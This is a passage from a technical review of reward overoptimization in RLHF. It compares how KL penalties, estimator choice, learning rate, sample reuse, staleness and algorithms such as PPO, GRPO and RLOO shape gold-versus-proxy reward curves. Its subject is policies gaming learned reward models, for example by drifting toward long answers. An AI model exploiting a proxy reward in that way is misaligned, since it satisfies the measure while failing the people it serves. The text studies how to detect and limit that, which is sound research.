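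The reply was explicitly a guess. Runs with larger penalties take many more steps to reach the same KL distance, and the extra steps might further exploit the proxy. If so, the extra proxy reward would vanish as the proxy improved, and the gold curves could still overlap. If the commenter was right, better proxies would instead turn the extra proxy reward into extra gold reward. A λ sweep with several proxy sizes could distinguish the two explanations, but the published sweep used only one proxy size.

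Another commenter asked whether the authors had quantified the equivalence between early stopping and the KL penalty. The authors had observed only that the gold curves overlap, and had no data on how far apart an early-stopped policy and a penalized policy are when both are the same distance from the initial policy.

They were also less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper. The paper warns that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. According to a reply in the thread, the same behavior had recurred in other environments but not with some other hyperparameters. Nobody in the thread named those hyperparameters or described what the gold curves did instead. This gap is serious because if the gold curves separate at another learning rate or batch size, then λ does change α or β there, and the early-stopping result holds only for particular hyperparameters.

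Even the runs with λ = 0 were constrained, because PPO's objective discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues describe this as an implicit KL penalty. In a well-tuned implementation, it also indirectly slows movement away from the starting policy. It seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why. "Overoptimization" here has to mean the gap between proxy and gold, since the gold curves were the same. Because their baseline already limits each update, the result may not carry over to an algorithm that doesn't.

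*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also interprets the sweep as showing that the KL penalty yields more proxy reward at the same KL distance but no more true reward. It still favors a penalty because the goal of training is often to increase some property, not maximize it, and without a penalty nothing in the objective limits the increase.

### Brakes that move the gold peak

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, compared KL penalties of several strengths with a regularizer that does not depend on distance from the starting policy. They reasoned that a proxy fails on answers unlike those in its training data, which are not necessarily the answers unlike the starting policy's. A KL penalty strong enough to keep the policy away from answers the proxy misjudges will also keep it away from many good answers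 that the proxy could have scored correctly.

They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold model and Alpaca-7B as the starting policy. The gold model relabeled 30,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each proxy had a second output that predicted the next token in the proxy's training data. When the policy writes a token that this output gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, their method, BSPO, trains the value function to assign −15 to the text up to that point, which is lower than any value normal text can have. Other tokens keep their usual targets. PPO then learns to avoid the unfamiliar tokens.

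To check the premise, they collected answers from ordinary PPO runs and paired each one with the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. In one run, the proxy picked the same winner as the gold model in 76 percent of pairs when the answers contained only familiar tokens, and in 58 percent when they contained unfamiliar ones. The corresponding figures were 72 and 62 percent in a second run with a different random seed, and 75 and 59 percent in a third. The share of answers with unfamiliar tokens grew during training.

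The runs with KL penalties overoptimized at smaller KL distances than BSPO, whose gold reward kept rising. Dai and colleagues do not compare penalty coefficients at the same KL distance, so their experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the overlap in the earlier sweep. It does show that KL distance alone does not determine gold reward, even with the same proxy and starting policy. BSPO also reached the highest gold reward of all the methods they tried. Wasted KL distance can't explain this, because it would have moved the peak without raising it.

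BSPO arguably changes the reward rather than the training recipe, since assigning a value of −15 to unfamiliar text works much like adding a second reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) explicitly changed the reward by fine-tuning the proxy to give lower scores to its own best-of-n winners while still predicting the original comparisons. They then ran PPO on a summarization task with no KL penalty. The resulting policy had a high KL distance but did about as well as policies trained with DPO and two related methods, or better. Whether a large KL distance is harmful therefore depends on what the reward model gets wrong at that distance.

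A KL penalty leaves those errors in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general argument that a proxy is still flawed when it is maximized over a smaller region. The penalty limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves, much as early stopping does. This would explain why λ did not change the gold curve while BSPO moved its peak.

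### What λ means in PPO and GRPO

Gao and colleagues added the KL penalty to the reward, as most PPO implementations do. Standard GRPO puts it in the loss and uses an estimator that Shah and colleagues showed has a biased gradient. How much this matters depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

Let q be the factor by which training has multiplied a token's probability, so q = π/π₀. *SeRL* (2025) lists three common estimators of KL distance, though its formulas have the ratio upside down. For answers that the current policy writes, they should be

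k1 = log q

k2 = (log q)²/2

k3 = log q + 1/q − 1

PPO and RLOO implementations usually subtract k1 from the reward, while GRPO adds k3 to the loss. k3 is a popular estimate of the KL divergence because it is never negative and its average equals the true value. But a term in the loss affects training only through its derivative, and a good estimate can have a poor derivative. For a single token, the correct penalty pushes the log-probability back in proportion to log q, whereas the derivative of k3 with respect to the log-probability is 1 − 1/q.

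| Token's probability relative to the start (q) | Correct push, log q | GRPO's push, 1 − 1/q |
|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | −3.0 | −19 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

A positive number pushes the token's probability down. The two columns nearly agree while the policy is close to its starting point. Later, GRPO's downward push on a token that has become more probable never exceeds 1, no matter how much the probability has risen. Its upward push on a token that has become rare is much too strong, but the policy seldom writes such tokens, so these corrections are infrequent but large.

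Averaged over the possible next tokens, the gradient of GRPO's KL penalty is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the direction in PPO's penalty. Shah and colleagues point out the resemblance. This divergence is large when the policy abandons answers that the starting policy favored, but it grows much less when the policy makes a rare answer more likely. Because exploits are often rare under the starting policy, a given λ may protect a GRPO run less than a PPO run at the distances where overoptimization begins. This follows from the formulas and is not a measured result.

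*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a fix that keeps k3 as the reported value but uses the derivative of k2, which is exactly log q. The fix is correct on average only when the policy trains on answers from its current version. On older answers, the gradient of k2 is also biased, though generally less than the gradients of k1 and k3.

Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss also affects training in ways that do not depend on the estimator. In Dai and colleagues' version of PPO, every token receives a reward of −λ log q, and the last token also receives the proxy reward. An early token's advantage therefore includes the penalties on later tokens, so training discourages openings that lead to unusual text. The penalty in GRPO's loss acts on each token separately. When PPO's clipping blocks an update to a token, it blocks both the reward and the penalty, whereas GRPO's separate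 penalty term stays active.

Vojnovic and Yun showed that the effective KL coefficient in GRPO is λ times the standard deviation of the rewards. According to Lambert, the open-source training library open-instruct uses a fixed λ of 0.05 in the loss. If the standard deviation within a group falls from 0.2 to 0.1 during training, the effective coefficient falls from 0.01 to 0.005, even though λ stays the same.

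Even within one algorithm, a fixed λ does not guarantee a fixed stopping point. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) notes that the same coefficient leads to different KL distances at different model sizes. Its experiments instead use a controller that adjusts λ during training to hold KL distance near 0.15, and the main findings also held with a fixed coefficient. The idea is an old one. Lambert describes the rule in the first paper to apply RLHF to language models:

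new λ = λ · (1 + 0.1e)

Here e is the relative error, (KL distance − target)/target, cut off at ±0.2, so λ changes by at most 2 percent per update. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same KL distance, which makes them comparable. If λ only sets where a run stops, choosing a target KL distance is a more direct way to set it.

### The one direct conflict

Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, although training may need more steps to reach that distance. He gives no data or citation for this. His point about extra steps agrees with the forum reply, but his claim about reduced overoptimization conflicts with the sweep by Gao and colleagues, whether overoptimization means a loss of gold reward or a gap between proxy and gold reward.

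| Quantity | Effect of a stronger penalty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Peak gold reward in a run of fixed length | Lower in 260 steps of online DPO | Raychev and colleagues |
| Gold reward at a given KL distance | No visible change | Gao and colleagues |
| Proxy–gold gap at a given KL distance | Wider | Gao and colleagues |

The three rows are compatible, because only the first depends on where each run ended. Only Lambert's statement conflicts with any of them. It could still be right for the hyperparameters that did not reproduce the overlap, since the paper does not report which way the gold curves separated. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because in the three-answer example, whether the exact penalized solution ranks above the REINFORCE policy depends on which answers are rare at the start.

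In a later lecture, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert calls the KL penalty the main tool against overoptimization in practice. That weaker claim is consistent with the sweep, because a penalty that only stops a run near its peak can still prevent most of the decline that follows.

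## Do learning rate, batch size and sample reuse change the curve?

None of the studies reported here fits α and β across learning rates, batch sizes or amounts of sample reuse. Most measured training stability or the quality of the final policy, and neither shows on its own whether the curve moved. The closest evidence comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They plotted gold reward against KL distance for two ways of applying the KL penalty, and the curves differed.

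### How noisy updates waste KL distance

Each update moves the policy partly in a direction that recurs from one update to the next (the signal) and partly in a random direction that depends on which answers the policy happened to sample (the noise). With learning rate η, the signal in t updates adds up to a movement proportional to ηt. Random steps partly cancel, so the noise adds up only to η√t. Since KL distance grows with the square of the movement,

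KL distance ≈ a(ηt)² + bη²t

where a and b depend on the strength of the signal and the noise. Two runs that have made equal progress have the same ηt, so the noise term is proportional to η. Cutting the learning rate tenfold and training ten times as long therefore gives the same progress with a tenth of the wasted KL distance.

The table below applies this to the illustrative recipe A, with α = 1 and β = 0.4. It assumes that noise at the original learning rate adds 5 nats of KL divergence by the time gold reward peaks, without affecting either reward.

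| | Gold reward at 1 nat | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 20.1 | 1.79 |
| Original learning rate | 0.71 | 25.1 | 1.79 |
| A tenth of that rate, ten times the steps | 0.97 | 20.6 | 1.79 |

Noise does the most damage early in the run, when the signal term, which grows with t², is still small compared with the noise term, which grows with t. Gold reward at a KL distance of 1 nat equals α in the fitted formula, so in this calculation a high learning rate mainly lowers α. This complicates the usual interpretation, because Gao and colleagues connected α with noise in the proxy, and sampling noise would have a similar effect. But in their runs KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as the signal term does, so noise probably wasted little of it.

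Batch size affects the curve through the same noise term. Quadrupling the minibatch halves the noise in each gradient. When noise makes up most of the gradient, the Adam optimizer rescales the update to about its old size, which doubles the signal in it. The run then needs half as many updates and wastes half as much KL distance, although it uses twice as many answers. By this argument, the waste is proportional to η divided by the square root of the minibatch size. In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues used a learning rate 4 times lower for minibatches 16 times smaller, which keeps that ratio constant.

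In PPO, however, changing the batch size also changes how tightly the algorithm controls its updates, as Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) point out in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. PPO uses the policy that generated the rollout both to correct for old data and as the reference point for clipping. Smaller rollouts update that reference point more often, so the policy can change more over the same number of answers. They solved this by clipping against a separate average of recent policies, which lets developers offset a smaller batch by adjusting other settings, at least when batches are small. Their experiments measured performance but had no second reward to reveal overoptimization.

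Wasted KL distance may be one reason the PPO and GRPO policies in the sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues fell short of the best achievable curve.

### Lower learning rates and shorter journeys

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts. They used RLOO with PPO's clipping and made 16 updates on each rollout of 64 answers. Some runs had a standard KL penalty with λ = 0.05. Others replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for writing answers to which it assigns low probability and does not depend on the starting policy. GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries, and the policy's win rate was used as the measure of true quality.

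| Parameters | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, rate 10⁻⁷ | Entropy bonus, rate 5 × 10⁻⁸ | KL penalty, rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Overoptimized | Stable | Not run | Stable |
| 2.8 billion | Overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized | Stable |
| 6.9 billion | Overoptimized | Stable | Not run | Stable |

The bonus contributed little to the stable runs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved on its starting policy about as much without the bonus as with it, so the low learning rate was enough to keep training stable.

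But every run made about one pass over the prompts, whatever its learning rate. A run at 10⁻⁷ therefore applied a tenth as much total learning rate as a run at 10⁻⁶ and, if signal dominates, covered about a hundredth of the KL distance. The stable runs may have followed the same curve and ended before the peak. Comparing the learning rates at equal KL distance would test this, but Çağatan and Akgün did not do so.

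The 2.8-billion-parameter model fits this explanation less well, since it overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, at KL distances similar to those where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not yet collapsed. The reward models started from fine-tuned language models, so each model size probably had its own reward model, which could explain the difference. The difference could also be chance, since each configuration was run with only one random seed.

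The KL measurements help explain why the penalty helped. With the KL penalty, distance from the starting policy rose at first and then grew slowly, and the KL divergence between successive policies stayed bounded. With the entropy bonus, distance from the starting policy grew roughly linearly for the smallest and largest models. Noise would produce linear growth at a constant learning rate, but these runs reduced the learning rate steadily to the end, which also flattens the growth that signal produces. The divergence between successive policies kept increasing with the entropy bonus, even at the lower learning rates. Tightening the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent this in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which still overoptimized.

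A low learning rate and tight clipping only slow the policy down, whereas the KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point and so pulls it back. Çağatan and Akgün reversed the sign of the entropy bonus so that it penalized improbable answers. With coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, the smallest model then trained stably at 10⁻⁶, a learning rate that had ruined it under a different objective. At 0.05, its win rate was competitive with the KL-penalized run's. No coefficient gave a stable improvement at 2.8 billion parameters.

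Among these comparisons, only those between runs without a reference policy change only the learning rate. All the KL-penalized runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so they cannot show whether λ and the learning rate interact. Gao and colleagues' caveat about hyperparameters in their λ sweep leaves that question open. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* also includes a learning-rate test, but uses it to compare algorithms.

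### Splitting a batch and reusing it

Reusing samples and splitting a rollout into minibatches both make the data stale, but reuse also repeats the same sampling errors. If minibatch size stays the same, the random errors in eight fresh minibatches partly cancel, so they add up to about 2.8 times the error in one. Eight passes over the same minibatch repeat the same error each time, so it doesn't cancel.

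*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how these settings affect reward hacking. It used answer length as the sign of hacking, since reward models often favor long answers regardless of content. A language model judged each policy against the starting policy, and a win score of 50 meant equal quality. Because the judge might also favor length, Chen and colleagues plotted the win score against average length and looked at the best score any run achieved at each length.

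The researchers used minibatches of 32 answers and collected 32, 64 or 256 answers at a time, so that 0, 50 or 87.5 percent of the training answers came from an older policy. Larger collections made long answers more likely and lowered the win score near the starting length, compared with using only fresh samples. The researchers had expected older samples to help, because an older policy is less likely to have learned the exploit. A smaller clipping range raised the best scores by around 2.5 points. A larger λ kept answers shorter but lowered the win score, and this effect nearly vanished once the reward was capped. Some caps improved the results, but only after careful tuning.

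Each of these comparisons also varied several other settings, including the learning rate, so the best score at each length shows what a developer can reach after tuning everything else. Changing one setting in a fixed recipe could have a different effect. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for tuning, and on this task changing the reward model helped more than changing the settings. They gave the reward model two outputs, trained one to track length and the other not to depend on it, and discarded the length output before training the policy. With either PPO or a REINFORCE variant, the modified reward model beat the original even when the original had a larger tuning budget.

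Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with GRPO, independently varying the number of passes over each batch and the number of minibatches within it. Splitting a batch into as many as 8 minibatches did not cause a collapse by itself. Training became unstable at around 8 passes, and most configurations had collapsed by 16. At 4 passes, which GRPO otherwise tolerated, splitting the batch into more minibatches could trigger a collapse.

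Their proposed replacement for clipping subtracts a penalty that grows with the change in a token's probability:

ρA − |A|(ρ − 1)²/(2ε)

Here ρ is the same probability ratio as in PPO's clipping rule. The maximum is at ρ = 1 + ε for a good token and 1 − ε for a bad one, where clipping begins, but the slope is different. With ε = 0.2, a good token that has become 10 percent more probable gets only half the usual push. At 40 percent, where clipping would apply no push, the penalty pushes the probability back down at full strength. Training was slower at first but usually tolerated more sample reuse.

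The mathematics runs used a checker that compared answers with the correct ones, so they had no separate gold reward. Çağatan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a learned reward model, keeping the default settings and changing only the clipping rule. GPT-4.1 judged the results.

| Clipping rule and KL penalty | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
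| Standard clipping, default λ | 18.2 | 7.3 |
| Standard clipping, λ = 0 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| Quadratic penalty, default λ | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Quadratic penalty, λ = 0 | 16.1 | 11.6 |

On the length-controlled scores, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers, the choice of clipping rule made a difference of 3 to 4 points, while removing the KL penalty changed the score by less than 1. Answers grew longer during training under standard clipping and stayed about the same length under the quadratic penalty. The quadratic penalty also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, with an average loss of 4 to 5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 12 to 16 percent under standard clipping. These results could mean that the quadratic penalty leads to better behavior at a given KL distance, or only that the policy moved less far, which is plausible for a method that slows training.

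### Staleness and collapse

Many developers now accept stale data to speed up training. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed generating new answers while training on older ones, so that neither process waits for the other. The policy therefore always learns from answers that an earlier version wrote.

The learning rate η determines how much that delay matters. If the policy is k updates ahead of the version that generated the data, its weights differ from that version's by the sum of those updates, each proportional to η. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* with every combination of four learning rates and three synchronization intervals S, the number of updates before the generating policy receives new weights. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems.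 The table gives the number of updates before training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

| Updates between synchronizations (S) | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with S × η at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. The timing of the collapse depended only on the learning rate η, and runs collapsed when the number of updates times η reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The agreement is this close partly because Song and colleagues could locate a collapse only to the nearest synchronization. Most configurations had one seed, but the 3-billion-parameter model had the same collapse times across three seeds at S = 32.

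A lower learning rate can therefore either delay the collapse or keep the run stable. At S = 32, lowering it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ only postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. Lowering it slightly further, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, kept the run stable for about 1,400 updates. A short run at 10⁻⁷ would have looked just as stable, so Çağatan and Akgün's stable runs might also have overoptimized later.

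The threshold for collapse differs between setups. Gao and colleagues probably made 128 updates per rollout at a learning rate between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The product of the two is 16 to 40 times the level at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed, yet Gao and colleagues could train well past the peak in gold score. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed in Song and colleagues' experiments, it had lasted twice as long as the Llama models did at the same learning rates.

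Collapse can be abrupt partly because training corrects for stale data by weighting each answer by its probability under the current policy relative to the old one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that stale data make these weights very uneven, so a few answers dominate the update. If the log-ratio of each token's probabilities varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the logarithm of a 400-token answer's weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the effective sample size is about 37 percent of the batch size. Doubling the per-token standard deviation reduces that to 2 percent. Their method lowers the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls.

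How stale the data can be without harming training depends on the algorithm. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy when the data were 16 updates old and collapsed at 32, while a method that controls the alignment of successive gradients stayed stable at both. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy stayed between 46.3 and 46.6 percent as the interval between synchronizations rose from 8 updates to 128. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that allowing older data slowed early learning when all other settings stayed the same.

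The KL penalty also affects training stability. In asynchronous runs with λ = 0.005, Shah and colleagues found that training was stable with the log-ratio estimator k1 in the reward or with k3 in the loss. It was less stable with the placements swapped or with no penalty. All four combinations of estimator and placement give biased gradients on stale data, so unbiased gradients can't explain why two of them were more stable.

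Collapse differs from overoptimization because the reward being optimized falls sharply instead of continuing to rise. When that reward comes from a checker for mathematics answers, it can hardly diverge from actual correctness. These experiments show which recipes are usable, but not whether a usable recipe with staler data has a different β.

| Evidence | Separate measure of quality | Compared at equal KL distance | One setting varied at a time |
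|---|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and Akgün, learning rate | Judge's win rate | No | Yes, without a reference policy |
| *ODIN*, several settings | Judge's win score at each length | No | No |
| Çağatan and colleagues, reuse and splitting | None | No | Yes |
| Çağatan and colleagues, clipping rule | Judges' win rates | No | Yes |
| Song and colleagues, learning rate and staleness | None | No | Yes, on a grid |
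| Ackermann and colleagues, penalty resets | Gold reward model | Yes | Reset length only |

### Resets that change the gold curve

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the synthetic design with newer models. They used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model to label 278,496 pairs of Reddit summaries, then trained the proxies on those labeled pairs. They compared GRPO with a fixed KL penalty to GRPO with *reference resets*, which replace the penalty's reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps. They made one update per batch and omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the algorithm was in effect REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each prompt.

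With an exact optimizer, resets would change only the effective λ. Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/λ), so k rounds multiply it by exp(kr/λ), which is the exact solution for a penalty of λ/k. Five rounds at λ = 0.3 should match a single run at λ = 0.06.

Actual training didn't follow this prediction. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets gave a higher gold reward at a given KL distance than any fixed λ that Ackermann and colleagues tried. Wasted KL distance can't explain the advantage either. Training with λ = 0.3 and resets gave a similar proxy reward at step 1,200 to training with λ = 0.06 and no resets, about where the theory predicts a match, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. If the two settings had produced the same behavior at different KL distances, equal proxy rewards would have come with equal gold rewards.

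| Share of summaries preferred to the reference (%) | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

The gold model judged these comparisons. The largest Qwen model gained nothing from resets, so the effect is not universal.

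Ackermann and colleagues explain it by the shape of the peak that training finds. At a sharp peak, a small change to the policy loses a lot of proxy reward. If true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, sharp differences in proxy reward must be errors. They derive a lower bound on the reward model's excess training loss, measured on the policy's own answers:

excess loss ≥ 2(σ(u) − σ(v))² · P

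P is the probability that two answers from the policy are close together but differ in proxy reward by more than u, and v is the most their true rewards can differ. With u = 3 and v = 0.5, the excess loss is at least 0.22P. The argument that flat peaks in the weights lead to a small P relies on the assumption that actions vary continuously with normally distributed noise, which does not describe a model that picks words. The experiments give the idea more support. Within each round, the gradient spiked and then shrank. As it shrank, the peak became less sharp and the proxy's error on the policy's answers fell.

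With 1,500 steps in total, longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL distance, apparently because the gradient kept shrinking after proxy reward had leveled off. Gradually weakening λ without resetting the reference helped, but less than resetting it did.

Part of the advantage of resets may have a simpler cause than flatness. The experiments used the standard KL penalty from the TRL training library, which for GRPO adds the k3 estimator to the loss. The gradient of this estimator is accurate only when the policy is close to the reference policy. Resets keep the two close, so they also keep the penalty's gradient accurate. Repeating the comparison with a correct penalty gradient would separate this effect from that of flatness.

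If flatness is the cause, the learning rate could change the gold curve in a second way. Plain gradient descent with finite steps behaves as if the loss included a penalty proportional to the learning rate times the squared size of the gradient. A higher rate might therefore steer the policy away from sharp exploits and raise the gold peak, even though its noise adds KL distance without improving reward. Adam changes this relationship, so the net direction of the effect is unclear.

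Ackermann and colleagues also penalized the gradient's size directly. They computed the gradient, moved the weights slightly along it, computed it again and used the difference to steer toward flatter regions. They tested this on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano labeling the training pairs and judging the results. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method won 59.2 percent of comparisons, versus 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. The gradient method used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the others 3 × 10⁻⁶, because each was tuned separately, and the win rates were not compared at equal KL distance.

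The whole pipeline was repeated three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a new starting policy and reward model each time. The KL-penalized runs won 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent of comparisons. Within each repetition, the win rates for the KL penalty, resets and gradient regularization differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The choice among these methods therefore mattered less than the starting policy and reward model.

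## Do PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE variants trace different curves?

In theory, PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE variants should trace different curves, but a search found no study that fits α and β to two policy-gradient algorithms against one gold model. Aouad and colleagues came closest, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and optimizing each proxy in two ways, but neither method trains a policy. Raychev and colleagues used one training method and fitted their gold ratings to the sizes of the policy and the judge, not to KL distance. The direct comparisons between algorithms measure proxy reward or the judged quality of the final policy, and none plots gold reward against KL distance.

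### Which differences could matter?

The choice of baseline should matter least, because it affects only the noise in the update, which can waste KL distance without leading to different behavior. With K answers per prompt, RLOO's leave-one-out average makes the variance of the advantages K/(K − 1) times what it would be if the baseline were the prompt's true expected reward. That factor is 2 for two answers and 1.33 for four. A batch average instead adds the variance in difficulty between prompts, which can be larger or smaller than the variance RLOO adds.

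Errors in PPO's value network can bias the policy update as well as add noise. At g = 1 in the advantage estimate, the network serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. The bias appears when g is below 1, because the policy then learns partly from the network's predictions instead of the reward. With g = 0.95, the final reward enters the advantage of a token 50 positions earlier with a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. The rest of the signal comes through the value network, which acts as a second learned proxy.

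Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at g = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward rose steadily with g up to 1, where the bias disappears. The algorithm introduced in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* instead did best at or near g = 0.95, although it sometimes learned faster at first with larger values. Gao and colleagues also used 0.95. If they treated chunks of up to 64 tokens as single actions, as *WebGPT* did, most of their answers had only a few actions, so the bias would have been small.

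Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *TIER*, a paper on training models to use software tools, that with one update per batch, clipping has no effect and PPO's objective has the same gradient as REINFORCE's. When Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates per batch, clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss, and removing it slightly improved the reward. Clipping can matter more in other training setups. Çağatan and colleagues changed length-controlled win rates by 3 to 4 points just by replacing the clipping rule.

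### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the average direction of the update, and therefore the objective that training optimizes, whereas subtracting a baseline does not. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with four answers each, and the proxy rewards are nearly tied on the first prompt but clearly different on the second. The last row shows an alternative from *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which subtracts the group's mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

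| | Near tie | Clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy rewards | 1.50, 1.50, 1.50, 1.54 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| RLOO advantages | −0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.04 | −1.33, −1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |
| GRPO advantages | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| Group mean, batch standard deviation | −0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.04 | −1.41, −1.41, 1.41, 1.41 |

GRPO most strongly reinforces the answer with a reward lead of 0.04. In the standard formulation of reward models, a lead of 0.04 means a 51 percent chance that a person would prefer that answer, compared with 88 percent for a lead of 2. RLOO reinforces the near-tied winner only 3 percent as strongly as the clear winners.

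A standardized advantage can never exceed √(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group, so Hu and colleagues overstate the problem when they warn that advantages explode as a group's standard deviation approaches zero. The limit is 1.73 for four answers, which the near tie reaches, and 3.9 for sixteen. However, the magnification of the original difference does grow without limit. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but the 0.0001 that Kulkarni and colleagues use would hardly affect the near tie, whose standard deviation is 0.017.

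The effect on the curve can be estimated. If proxy rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, an exact run moves s²/2λ² nats on that prompt, so it spends most of its KL distance where answers differ most. GRPO's effective penalty coefficient is λs. Substituting it gives 1/2λ² nats on every prompt, however close the answers are. At the same average KL distance d², the gains in proxy reward are

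exact run: √2 · d · √(average of s²)

GRPO: √2 · d · (average of s)

The second is never larger than the first. If s is 1 on half the prompts and 0.02 on the other half, GRPO gets 72 percent of the exact run's gain. This estimate is rough because GRPO's solution resembles the exact one only while the policy is close to its starting point.

The effect on gold reward depends on why the proxy scores near-tied answers differently. If the differences are random error, GRPO wastes half its KL distance in this example. The illustrative recipe A would then go from α = 1 and β = 0.4 to α = 0.81 and β = 0.28, and its gold peak would move from 20 to 40 nats without changing height. But if the proxy slightly favors longer answers everywhere, GRPO turns that faint bias into a strong push toward length on every near-tied prompt, which could also lower the peak.

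Dividing by the standard deviation can also protect against exploits. If one answer to a prompt scores 10 and the other three score 0, RLOO gives it an advantage of 10, while GRPO gives it at most 1.73. An exploit with an extreme score therefore has less influence relative to other prompts under GRPO. GRPO may overoptimize more or less than RLOO, depending on whether the reward model's worst errors are small and common or large and rare.

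With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards shifts weight toward prompts on which the policy nearly always fails or succeeds. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that if the success rate is p, RLOO weights a prompt's gradient by p(1 − p) and GRPO by the square root of that. A prompt with a 50 percent success rate therefore gets about 13 times the weight of one with a 2 percent rate under RLOO, but only 3.6 times under GRPO. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward contribute nothing to the update. A learned reward model rarely gives different answers the same score, however, so almost every group contributes an update of normal size, even when the differences in score are meaningless.

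Kulkarni and colleagues found that the choice of normalization made little difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to chain tool calls. GRPO, a batch-normalized version of it and another variant, DAPO, performed comparably. But the reward came from checking the calls, running them and comparing the final answer with the correct one, so the experiment did not test how the variants respond to a reward model's errors.

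### The largest sweep

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO with the best achievable curve on two tasks. For summarization, they trained Pythia-1B on the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. For safety, they trained Zephyr-7B on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Each run is measured by its largest gain in proxy reward at KL distances up to 7.96 nats for TL;DR and 9.14 nats for BeaverTails. The table gives the lowest and highest of these gains across runs.

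| Method | TL;DR, Pythia-1B | BeaverTails, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.011–0.214 (15 runs) | 0.918–2.084 (13 runs) |
| GRPO | 0.175–0.282 (15 runs) | 1.886–2.117 (13 runs) |
| Best-of-n | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| Best achievable | 0.387 | 2.764 |

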